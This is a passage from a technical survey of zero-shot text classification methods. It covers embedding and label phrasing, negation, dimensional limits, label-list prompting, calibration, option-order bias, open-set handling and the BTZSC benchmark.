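GILE beat the ordinary classifier on seen headings, which earlier joint models had failed to do. It was also the best complete model on unseen headings, but the unseen heading it ranked first was still wrong for 92% of articles. One likely reason is that it learned its word vectors from the task alone, so its vectors for a new heading's words reflected only how the training articles had used them. The last row shows a trade-off between seen and unseen headings, although this variant also had a much smaller joint space (100 dimensions instead of 500), which may explain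 part of the difference.

### Short names

A label may be a single word while the text is a whole article, and Maheshwari and Raina argue that a fixed encoder handles this difference in length and structure poorly. In their tests, F2LLM, an embedding model with 1.7 billion parameters, got 43.3% right on the four AG News topics using one-word labels, where guessing would get 25%. Ma and colleagues' unmodified BERT, a much smaller model that read text and label together, got 78.3% on the same dataset.

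Hu and colleagues compared bare intent names with one-sentence descriptions in a fixed style, using four collections of user requests with between 7 and 150 intents each. For example, "car rental" became "User wants to rent a car". They ran twelve embedding models without training them on the tasks and scored them by the average of accuracy and macro-F1 (macro-F1 alone for one collection). Descriptions raised the average score across the twelve models from 56.2 to 67.5. The weakest model with descriptions matched the strongest with bare names, at 64.9. The descriptions added fewer than seven tokens (words or pieces of words) on average and nearly always kept a word from the name, so much of the gain probably came from phrasing the label as a sentence about a user. There were exceptions, such as GTE-Base, which fell from 55.7 to 52.6 on requests about air travel.

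### Names with several meanings

Two classes with the same name share a vector, so no text can be closer to one than to the other. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) found this problem in a large image collection, where "cairn" names both a pile of memorial stones and a breed of dog. The word's vector lay among those of words for stones and monuments, so the dog class was in the wrong place. Accuracy was clearly higher on classes whose names were used in their main sense, and it was poor on test sets made up only of secondary senses.

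The vectors in that experiment were fixed for each word. A modern encoder adjusts a word's vector to its context, but a one-word label supplies no context. Suppose the bank had a label "interest". A person would take it to mean interest on savings because the other labels are about accounts and cards. Embedding scoring encodes each label separately, so the other labels don't affect the vector for "interest", and the developer has to write the missing context into the label.

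### How the label is phrased

Xiao (2024), in *Rephrased Labels Improve Zero-Shot Text Classification by 30%*, tried 17 ways of phrasing a label with two embedding models from Jina AI. This is a company's test of its own models, but it reports the losses along with the gains. These are some of the F1 scores for the model jina-embeddings-v2-base-en:

| Phrasing | News topics | Emotions | Tweet sentiment | Question types |
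|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label alone | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| "This news is about ..." | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| "This is seriously about ..." | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| The label four times in a row | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The 30% in the title matches the relative gain from "This is seriously about" on tweets, the best of its four results. On question types, every rephrasing lowered the score. The labels there were abbreviations such as "HUM" and "ENTY", and putting an abbreviation in a sentence doesn't explain what it stands for. Repeating the label was the best phrasing for tweets and the worst for news, which also suggests that length is not the deciding factor. On news, the second model scored best with a different phrasing from the first, "How does ... impact our daily lives?"

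The differences between phrasings are as large as those often used to rank models, and finding the best phrasing takes labelled examples, as it does with entailment hypotheses. Aarab gives every model the same sentence for each dataset, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive". This makes the comparison even-handed, but another sentence might change the ranking.

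### Negation and fine distinctions

Cao compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine embedding models put the original closer to the negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. In a larger test, Cao took pairs of sentences with human similarity ratings and added a negated version of the first sentence to each pair. Among the pairs that people had rated most similar (0.8 to 1), the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77% of the time.

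*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined software that uses a cosine threshold to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug ...". The cosine was 0.96, above the cutoff of 0.60, so the rewrite passed the check. The check caught none of 56 changes of this kind.

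Frias also gives a reason to distrust comparisons like Cao's. Adding "not" keeps nearly all the words of a sentence, while a paraphrase replaces many of them, so a test that compares the two partly measures shared words. When Frias built a test in that way, every reversal scored higher than every faithful rewrite in 13 of 18 cases. Frias built a second test in which reversals and faithful rewrites shared equally many words with the original. On this test, the chance that a faithful rewrite scored higher than a reversal ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across the nine encoder set-ups, where 0.5 is guessing. On the clearest contrast, a full reversal against a paraphrase, the two strongest reached 0.79 to 0.90. The test had only 80 pairs, but it shows that some vectors do encode the difference between a reversal and a faithful rewrite.

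If the vectors do encode negation, cosine similarity is part of the reason it has little effect on the score. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reaches this conclusion for models that match images with captions. Adding "not" to a concept moved the caption's vector by about 31% of its length, in a similar direction for different concepts. But images with and without the concept barely differed along that direction, so the shift hardly affected how well captions and images matched. Cosine similarity sums contributions from all dimensions, and those for topic tend to outweigh the few that carry negation.

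Cao's remedy changes the weights in this sum. For a text T, its paraphrase P and its negation N, each dimension k contributes v_k to the difference cos(T, P) - cos(T, N). Cao averages v_k over a set of such triples and weights dimension k in proportion to exp(a v_k), where the constant a sets the strength of the reweighting, so dimensions that separate paraphrases from negations count for more. This improved the handling of negation without retraining the encoder, but Cao recommends it only for tasks where negation matters, because topic labels depend on the other dimensions.

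Labels can be hard to separate even without negation. Hu and colleagues found that vectors of user requests captured the object mentioned better than the action requested, so "add to playlist" and "play music" were easy to confuse, since both are about songs. When the three best-scoring intents share such an object, their fix blanks it out in the request, encodes what is left and adds that vector to the original one. For the bank's message, this would remove "topup" and give more weight to "all done" and "gone again". Combining the fix with a paraphrase of each request gave further gains across a range of models.

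### What a single vector cannot represent

Some of the limits are mathematical. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a search engine that must return the k relevant documents out of n, where any combination of k documents may be the right answer to some query. All vectors have length 1 and d numbers, and every relevant document must score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. Then

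d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of n.

The proof compares two queries with different answers. The first query's score for some document i must exceed its score for some document j by at least 2γ, and the second query's score for j must exceed its score for i by at least as much. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them fit, and there must be one for each possible answer.

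In classification, the text is the query and the labels are the documents. If exactly one label is correct, n labels give only n possible answers. With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, the formula gives a minimum of 2 dimensions for the bank's 77 intents and 3 for Lake's 911 occupations. Existing encoders have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Choosing several labels can take more dimensions than choosing one. If 77 labels are spaced evenly around a circle, any of them can be the nearest to a text, because the text's vector can point straight at it. But the two nearest labels are always neighbours, so only 77 of the 2,926 possible pairs can be the top two. Allowing the other pairs takes more dimensions, and the number needed grows with the number of correct labels per text. For GILE's biomedical headings, with 11 correct out of 26,104, the formula gives at least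 40 dimensions if every combination can occur. For 1,000 correct answers out of a million, it gives 3,296, more than most encoders have. For a given set of combinations, the number needed in practice is higher than this minimum. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, with no language involved, they needed more than 18 dimensions to represent every pair out of 100 documents, where the formula gives 4. But few tasks use every combination, so the requirement may be lower.

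They also built a search test, LIMIT, whose queries ask who likes a certain thing and always have two correct answers. With 50,000 documents, the embedding models they tested struggled to find even 20% of the answers in their top 100 results. With only 46 documents, the best models still found fewer than 60% in their top two, although 12 dimensions are enough to represent this smaller version of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a generative model that read all 46 documents together, answered every query correctly.

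Later work has questioned whether dimension is the obstacle. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough for the largest possible margin. If the margin can be arbitrarily small, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, which is 3 for a single correct label.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document vectors of 20 search datasets fixed and optimised a vector for each query to rank the right documents as high as possible. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved over 95% of the right documents. Vectors from real encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%, even after fine-tuning. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned encoder with 2,560 dimensions learned its training queries perfectly but retrieved only 6.8% of the right documents for new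 queries. A model that keeps one vector per word and matches words individually retrieved 99.8%. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, prove that some ranking tasks need exponentially larger single vectors than sets of vectors, so there are geometric limits too. For a classifier that picks one label, though, the harder problem is learning an encoder that puts the message's vector close to the right label.

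### Instructions, descriptions and separate encoders

Some newer encoders accept an instruction along with the text, so the same message can have one vector for its topic and another for its emotion. Instructions have helped only unevenly so far. InstructOR, the instruction-trained model in Hu and colleagues' comparison, scored 52.9 with bare intent names and 65.1 with descriptions, both below the average of the twelve models. In Cao's polar bear example, the one model that gave a tie was trained on instructions, and a tie is slightly better than the other models' results but still wrong. Weller and colleagues saw better results on LIMIT from Promptriever, which was trained on more varied instructions, but it was still far from solving the test.

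The evidence for fuller label descriptions is stronger, and developers no longer have to write them by hand. Wu and colleagues use a large language model to write a definition of each label, a set of keywords, and a rule for telling apart each pair of easily confused labels. Definitions and keywords fit well into a label's vector, but rules are harder to use. For example, "Choose this if the money arrived and was then taken back, not if it never arrived" mentions both situations, so an encoder that gives little weight to "not" may move the label closer to the messages the rule is meant to exclude.

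Separate encoders for text and label can each adapt to the length and style of their own input. Lake trained two such encoders on the same advertisements as the pair model. They reached a macro-AP of 0.457 on the occupations in the training data, against 0.575 for the pair model, and 0.251 on new occupations, less than half the pair model's score. With training examples for every occupation, they reached 0.521 over the full list, still below the pair model. Fine-tuning therefore taught the encoders much more about the occupations in the training data than about how to match an advertisement with a new one.

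## Giving a generative model the list of labels

A generative language model continues a text one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Label-list prompting uses the model as a classifier by putting the message, all the candidate labels and a question into one prompt. Separate encoders compute each label's vector without access to the message or the other labels, but a prompt puts them all in one sequence, so attention can relate the label "reverted" both to "gone again" in the message and to the label "failed" on the next line. This should give the model label-context awareness, the ability to interpret a label in light of the others on offer.

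### Two ways to read the answer

Suppose the prompt contains the bank's message ("I thought my topup was all done but now the money is gone again"), lists the five intents with the letters A to E, and asks for the letter of the best match. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score z. The developer takes the scores of the five letters, ignores the rest, and applies the softmax function:

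p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over the K labels on the list. The answer is the label with the highest p_k. With invented scores, the bank's message might come out like this:

| Letter | Intent | z_k | p_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | top_up_reverted | 6.1 | 0.66 |
| B | top_up_failed | 5.4 | 0.33 |
| C | card_arrival | 0.9 | below 0.01 |
| D | exchange_rate | 0.2 | below 0.01 |
| E | lost_or_stolen_card | 0.7 | below 0.01 |

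The entailment model's scores for the same message added up to 1.85 because it scored each label separately. The generative model's scores add up to 1 across the list, so evidence for one top-up intent lowers the score of the other.

A longer list adds little computation. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports that the intent names in BANKING77 average 3.5 tokens in Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta. All 77 names therefore add about 270 tokens to a single prompt, whereas a pair model processes the message 77 times.

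The letters matter because comparing the probabilities of the label names instead causes problems. Comparing only the first tokens fails when two names start with the same token, as top_up_reverted and top_up_failed do, and comparing whole names introduces other distortions.

The other way to read the answer is to let the model write it and then parse the text. This is the only option when a service returns text without probabilities, and it allows the model to reason before it answers. The parser has to handle "Top-up reverted.", a reply that mentions two intents, and a reply such as "refund problem" that isn't on the list. An unconstrained model can produce any string, and only the prompt or its training steers it towards the acceptable ones. Fine-tuning on the answer format nearly solves this. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe,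 Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model fine-tuned on question answering produced one of the given options 99.4% of the time on a science test.

One fix for models without such training is to use an embedding model to match their output to the nearest label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested this on BANKING77 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and five solved examples in the prompt. Macro-F1 was 47.5, against 37.8 for comparing the probabilities of the label names. The matching step can make mistakes, however, and it shares the weakness of embeddings on labels that have an object in common. Restricting the answer to the letters on the list, as the softmax does, rules out replies that are not on the list.

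### When several wordings share the probability

Early work with generative models usually left the labels out of the prompt. The developer gave the model the text and a cue such as "The customer's problem is:", then compared the probabilities of the label names as continuations. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a flaw in this method with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model will put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option. Because the probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, this leaves very little for "whirlpool bath", and a wrong but common word such as "puddle" can score higher. In the bank's case, "missing money", "a refund" and "a top-up that disappeared" would all take probability from top_up_reverted.

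Their remedy is to divide by how likely the label was before the model read the text:

score(t_k) = P(t_k | x) / P(t_k | d),

where d is a short phrase that fits the task but carries no information about the text, such as "The customer's problem is:" on its own. They call the logarithm of this ratio domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). A rare name now wins if the text makes it much more likely than it was before. These are accuracies in percent for the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), with no examples in the prompt:

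| Task | Plain probability | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 33.2 | 58.0 |
| Common-sense questions | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 47.2 | 58.4 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 75.4 | 74.7 |

Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, PMI was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the datasets.

It is less clear whether competition between wordings explains these gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on a dataset of causes and effects, where the model might choose between "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" to continue "The bar closed because". They reversed the items so that the model scored "the bar closed" after each cause. The scored words are then the same for both options, so different wordings cannot compete. If competition had caused the errors, plain probability should do better on the reversed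 items. Its accuracy hardly changed. For the four sizes of GPT-3, it went from 68.4%, 75.8%, 79.2% and 85.2% to 68.4%, 76.8%, 79.0% and 83.6%. PMI scored between 74.4% and 89.2% on the original items. Reversal also made some items less natural, which may have hidden a gain, but PMI must be correcting something besides competition, probably a general preference for common phrases.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to bound the effect directly. Add up the probabilities of all the listed answers and call the total M. Whatever is left, 1 - M, is the most that synonyms could have taken. Competition therefore can't have changed the answer if

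1 - M < P(best answer) - P(second-best answer).

If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, "whirlpool bath" would still be the more probable label even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle".

They then showed that putting the options in the prompt removes most of the problem. On a large exam-style test, the answer options together received almost no probability when the prompt didn't list them and 67% on average when it did, even without the question. With lettered options and one solved example, the total was close to 100% for all six models. For the instruction-tuned models (trained to follow written instructions) given two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers.

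Raising the total probability on the answer options did not always improve accuracy. Two older models without instruction tuning, OPT 30B and a small GPT-3, were most accurate when the options were not in the prompt. The strongest models, text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5, needed to see the options, and dividing by the prior probability (PMI) generally lowered their accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend lettered options and no PMI for instruction-tuned models. Their experiments stop at models from 2022, but the reason applies more generally, because a prompt that names the allowed answers leaves little probability for synonyms.

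PMI also scores each label separately. Holtzman and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't enough when options refer to one another, as "all of the above" does. The two top-up intents have a milder form of this problem.

### A preference for some answers, whatever the text

A model can favour a label before it is given any text to classify. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, classified encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent categories with GPT-3 and no examples. The model answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often it chose a category had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the category's name is on the web.

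Examples in the prompt add two more biases. The model tends to predict the label that is most common among the examples, and the label of the last few examples. With three positive examples followed by one negative, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of film reviews negative.

To measure the bias, Zhao and colleagues put a text without content, such as "N/A", where the review would go. With one positive and one negative example in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. They then divide each label's probability by the one it received for the empty input:

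q_k = p_k(x) / p_k("N/A").

The predicted label is the one with the highest q_k. This contextual calibration needs no labelled data, only one extra run of the model for each prompt. For the largest GPT-3 with no examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News, from 22.0% to 59.7% on the encyclopedia entries, and from 71.6% to 75.8% on film reviews.

The first of these gains looks smaller beside Holtzman and colleagues' results. With their AG News prompt, the same model scored 75.4% using plain probabilities, so changing the prompt helped as much there as calibration did. The bias is real, but a poorly performing prompt exaggerates the benefit of removing it.

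### Long and short label names

Zhao and colleagues mostly dealt with single-token labels. The probability of a longer label is the product of its token probabilities, each below 1, so longer names tend to score lower. Taking the geometric mean per token corrects for length but favours names that are easy to complete, such as "Business & Finance", where "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found both effects when Llama 3.1 classified Yahoo questions. It chose "Health" and "Sports" far too often with plain products, and "Business & Finance" too often with the per-token mean.

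Their remedy, normalised contextual calibration, does both corrections in turn. It takes the per-token mean for the text, then divides by the per-token mean for inputs without content. Invented numbers for three of the bank's intents show why both are needed:

| Label name | Token probabilities for the message | Product | Per-token mean | Per-token mean for "N/A" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
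| top up reverted | 0.02, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.0009 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 2.7 |
| top up failed | 0.02, 0.9, 0.10 | 0.0018 | 0.122 | 0.071 | 1.7 |
| exchange rate | 0.003, 0.95 | 0.0029 | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.9 |

Only the ratio gives the right intent. The product gives "exchange rate", which is unrelated to the message but is one token shorter. The per-token mean gives "top up failed", because "failed" often follows "top up".

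On BANKING77, with five examples in the prompt, the normalised method raised the macro-F1 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 37.8 to 59.5. Applying Zhao and colleagues' calibration to the full products gave 0.1, worse than guessing. Short names have high probabilities for the empty input, so dividing by those probabilities lowered their scores so much that long names won regardless of the text. The normalised method also beat the alternatives on most datasets without any examples, and it helped the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On AG News, where the names are short and the examples already covered all four topics, it lowered the score from 83.8 to 78.0.

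These prompts did not list the labels, so the experiments test ways of scoring label names rather than label-list prompting itself. With lettered options, every answer is one token long, so most of these methods become unnecessary.

### The order of the list

Listing the options creates a new problem, because their order can change the model's answer. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, rearranged the options of multiple-choice questions for GPT-4 and InstructGPT. For each question, they looked for one order that made the model answer correctly and another that made it answer wrongly. GPT-4's accuracy on logic puzzles was 92.3% in the original order, 8.1 points lower with the worst orders and 5.0 points higher with the best. On abstract algebra, its accuracy was 57.0% in the original order, 30 points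 lower with the worst orders and 23 points higher with the best. The largest gap between the worst and best orders for InstructGPT was 74 points.

Those ranges run from the worst to the best ordering, chosen with knowledge of the correct answers, so ordinary variation is much smaller. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that order matters when the model is uncertain between its top two or three options and is also biased towards certain positions. As evidence, they report that the range was wider on tests where the models made more errors, and that InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on over 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was. Many of these questions had two similar options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive".

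The bank's message fits this description. In the invented scores above, top_up_reverted led top_up_failed by 6.1 to 5.4. Suppose 0.5 of top_up_reverted's score came from being first on the list. If the two intents swap places, top_up_reverted drops to 5.6 and top_up_failed rises to 5.9. The model now answers top_up_failed, with a probability of 0.57 against 0.42. A message about a lost card, where the right intent might lead by 5, would get the same answer in any order.

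Averaging over label orders cancels such a bonus. Over the two orders here, top_up_reverted averages 0.54 and top_up_failed 0.45. Putting each label in each position once takes as many prompts as there are labels, so the bank's full list would need 77 runs per message. A pair model needs the same number of runs, but each input is much shorter.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also found that putting the two leading options first and last increased the bias, while putting them next to each other reduced it. A bank can apply this by listing similar intents together, although the finding comes from two models that are now old.

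### Order in current models

Of the failures of prompting, order dependence has the best evidence from recent models. Zhao et al. and Holtzman et al. tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the newest models that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested were Llama 3.1 and others of its generation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a 57-subject exam test four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, C and D. A model without position bias would score the same each time. The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst position, without examples in the prompt:

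| Model | Answers directly | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. Their results for direct answers only partly support this, since Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 have wider gaps than Qwen3-8B. Step-by-step reasoning has a more consistent effect than model size and narrows the gap for most models. Bias was often stronger in other languages. With step-by-step prompting, for example, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no bias in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes a long chain of reasoning before answering.

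Users of a classifier may care more about individual answers than about average accuracy, which can stay the same when some answers become right and others become wrong. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often answers changed when the numbering of the scale was reversed. Ten frontier models placed 200 film reviews on a five-point scale, with 1 meaning "very negative" in one prompt and "very positive" in the other. After the answers were converted to the same scale, the share of reviews that changed class was lowest for GPT-5.4 (8.5%). It was 10.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 19.5% for both Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick.

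Some of these changes would happen without the reversal. When Wang and colleagues ran the same prompt twice with random sampling, which most deployed systems use, between 0% and 16% of the classes changed. The effect of reversal was distinguishable from this noise for six of the ten models. The prompts also contained 25 labelled reviews, so the test was not zero-shot. In separate tests on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, removing the examples raised accuracy by 7.1 points but also the share of changed answers by 6.9 points.

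The number of classes made the most consistent difference. Going from five classes to three cut the share of changed answers on Qwen3-8B by 16.3 points and raised accuracy by 25 points. This fits the uncertainty explanation, since "positive" and "very positive" are close in meaning. *Maya a1* (2026) reports results on easier tasks, in which the 31-billion-parameter model gemma4-31b sorted short texts into three to five options, with every rotation of the list. Its accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.4%, and at most 2.4% of its answers changed, though the three test sets had only 58 to 106 items each. On one of them, Laya, a non-generative model that also reads all the options at once, changed 31.7% of its answers, so order dependence isn't limited to generative models.

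Remedies for sensitivity to label order have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues tried contextual calibration on Qwen3-8B, but it lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and increased the share of answers that changed with label order by 3.3 points. PriDe, which estimates and removes a model's preference for certain option letters, made almost no difference. Averaging over the two label orders removes the dependence on which one the developer picks, but it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

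Reasoning doesn't always remove sensitivity to order either. Qwen3-8B was 3 points more accurate in thinking mode, but the share of its answers that changed when the scale was reversed was 9.4 points higher. Li and colleagues measured accuracy by position on questions with unrelated options, while Wang and colleagues reversed the meaning of the numbers on a scale, which is a harder test. A developer with a list of similar intents can check for order effects cheaply by running a few hundred messages with the list in two different orders and counting the answers that change.

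### Scoring the text instead of the label

Most of these problems arise because the model scores the label. Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023), in *GEN-Z*, score the text. They write a description z of each label, such as "This Reddit post contains hate speech about race", and ask how probable the text x is as a continuation of it. By Bayes' rule,

P(t_k | x) ∝ P(x | t_k) P(t_k),

and if all labels are equally likely beforehand, the last factor drops out. To depend less on any one wording, they write about ten paraphrases of each description and add up the results:

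t̂ = the t_k with the largest Σ_z P(x | z), summed over the descriptions z of t_k.

For the message to the bank, the model compares how likely the text is after "This message to a bank is about a top-up that went through and was then reversed" and after "This message to a bank is about a top-up that failed". The words "all done" are less likely if the payment never went through.

The scored string is now the same for every label. A rare or long label name suffers no penalty, synonyms can't take its probability, and there is no list whose order could matter. It is the same idea as Holtzman and colleagues' reversed items. These are macro-F1 scores in percent for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, without examples:

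| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia entries | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label, one description | 69.5 | 34.8 | 42.5 | 24.9 |
| PMI, one description | 74.5 | 54.6 | 61.7 | 31.4 |
| PMI, context and several descriptions | 72.3 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 37.8 |
| Probability of the text, one description | 80.0 | 64.9 | 71.7 | 30.3 |
| GEN-Z (probability of the text, context and several descriptions) | 91.7 | 77.0 | 80.1 | 32.7 |

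On news, scoring the text accounted for 30 of the 42 points gained, and paraphrases added the other 12. On film reviews, scoring the text accounted for a little under half of the 22-point gain. Naming the source of the text in the descriptions raised film reviews from 80.0 to 87.1 before any paraphrasing. On emotions, PMI with several descriptions did better. On encyclopedia entries, most errors involved the album, film and written work categories, whose descriptions overlapped.

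The descriptions can also include facts about the people involved. For example, whether an email is polite depends partly on who reads it. When the description gave the reader's age and education, the accuracy of GPT-2 Large on a politeness test rose from 80.1% to 83.3%.

GEN-Z lacks two advantages of label-list prompting. It needs a separate run for each description of each label, so ten descriptions of each of 77 intents would take 770 runs per message. It also scores each label without the others, so the description of top_up_failed has to exclude reversed payments explicitly. The method requires the probability of a given input text, which a service that returns only written answers doesn't provide. Kumar and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models because these are trained to produce answers rather than to continue text. They tested only base models from 2019 to 2023 with at most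 13 billion parameters, so their results don't show that GEN-Z would outperform a current assistant given lettered options.

### When no label fits

If a customer asks when the nearest branch opens, none of the five intents is right. The softmax still gives them probabilities that sum to 1, and the highest may look like a confident answer. This is called the open-set problem. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) gives authorship checks as another example, where the writer may not be on the list of suspects.

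One remedy is to add "none of these" as a sixth option, which a model can use without any training. Calibration is again difficult, because the model needs a threshold for how poorly the best label can fit before it chooses "none of these". A model fine-tuned on a fixed list never learns this threshold, because every training text had a correct label on the list.

*Beyond the Known* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnLLM, which trains a language model to answer "unknown" when the correct label isn't listed. Each training prompt lists only a sampled subset of the known labels. The bank's message might appear once with top_up_reverted on the list, and the model should choose it. It might appear again with only top_up_failed, card_arrival and exchange_rate, and the model should then answer "unknown". Every labelled message can therefore serve as a counterexample to the labels that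 don't fit it, including the wrong label the model is most likely to choose. Chao and colleagues' image classifiers lacked such counterexamples.

Chen and colleagues report that UnLLM beat the best earlier methods on six benchmarks. The sampling also makes the answer depend on the list in the prompt, which is close to what a zero-shot classifier needs. But open-set tests reward a model for rejecting a text from a new class, not for naming the class. The results therefore don't show whether the model would start using mortgage_application if the bank later added it to the list, or keep answering "unknown".

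### Labels that don't mean what they usually mean

Organisations often define labels in ways the names don't suggest, a case the preceding examples leave out. The bank might decide that top_up_failed covers every top-up whose money isn't in the account, including reversed ones, and use top_up_reverted only for reversals that the customer requested. The correct answer for the message would then be top_up_failed, even though the ordinary meanings of the two names suggest otherwise. A prompt can include such a rule, which an embedding or a bare label name can't express, but the model has to follow the written definition over what it learned in pretraining.

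Content moderation depends on labels that can be redefined in the prompt, because each platform has its own rules on harassment or hate speech and changes them often. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models from October 2025, takes a written policy and the content to be judged, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict. A platform can change its policy without retraining the model. OpenAI warned at the release that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that reasoning about every item is slow and expensive. DynaGuard, an academic model from the same year, is also trained to judge conversations against rules that the user writes.

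A model can score well on a moderation test while ignoring the policy if the policy agrees with common ideas of harassment. A better test gives the model the same text under two policies that require opposite verdicts and measures how often its verdict changes as it should.

Wang and colleagues' reversed scale is a small version of that test, since it asks a model to treat 1 as the best score. They also tested Qwen3-8B without the key to the numbers, so that only the labelled examples showed what each number meant. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, but the share of answers that changed when the scale was reversed rose by 48.8 points. The model therefore relied heavily on the written key when it had one, and without it seems to have gone back to the usual meaning of the numbers.

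Words were harder to redefine than numbers. The share of answers that changed on reversal was 59.5 points higher with word labels than with number labels, while accuracy in the normal order was 1.3 points higher. If the reversal attached each word to the opposite class, as it does with the numbers, the model was mostly using "positive" in its ordinary sense and ignoring the definition in the prompt. Neutral identifiers raised accuracy by 6.5 points and left the effect of reversal almost unchanged. These figures come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the frontier models in the same study were tested only with numbers. For a label with an unusual definition, it may be better to give the model the definition under a code such as K7 and leave out the misleading name.

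## The same tests for 38 models: the BTZSC benchmark

The earlier experiments used different datasets, label wordings and measures, so their scores are hard to compare. Aarab's BTZSC benchmark tests 38 models on the same 22 English datasets, with the same label wordings and no labelled examples. It covers entailment models, embedding models, rerankers and generative models prompted with the label list, plus three pretrained encoders without further training as a baseline. It does not include joint label encoders.

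### The datasets and the scoring rules

Aarab sorts the datasets into four types of task:

| Type | Datasets | Labels per dataset | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 11 | 2 to 56 | news, party manifestos, toxic comments |
| Sentiment | 6 | 2 or 3 | reviews of films, apps and restaurants |
| Intent | 3 | 2 to 77 | BANKING77, commands to a voice assistant |
| Emotion | 2 | 6 and 32 | social media posts, conversations |

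The average text length ranges from 8 tokens for the voice commands to 293 for one set of film reviews. The datasets and the sentences that express the labels come from the pool that Laurer and colleagues assembled to train their entailment model. Each kind of model has one scoring rule. Entailment models pick the label with the highest entailment score, embedding models the one with the highest cosine, and generative models the one whose letter is most probable. Rerankers treat the text as a search query and the label sentences as documents, and pick the most relevant label sentence.

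Aarab computes macro-F1 for each dataset and takes the plain average of the 22 results. A dataset with two labels therefore counts as much as BANKING77.

### How a reranker classifies

Many search engines work in two steps. An embedding model retrieves a hundred or so documents, and a reranker then reads the query together with each document and puts the documents in a better order. The strongest reranker in BTZSC is Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a generative language model that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, trained to answer one question. Its prompt contains an instruction, a query and a document, and asks whether the document meets the requirements. The only permitted answers are "yes" and "no". Training raises the probability of the correct answer l for each pair of query q and document d by minimising

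loss = -log p(l | q, d).

For classification, Aarab's instruction asks the model to "retrieve relevant label descriptions that best match the text". The score for label t_k comes from the raw scores z of the two answer tokens:

p_k = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

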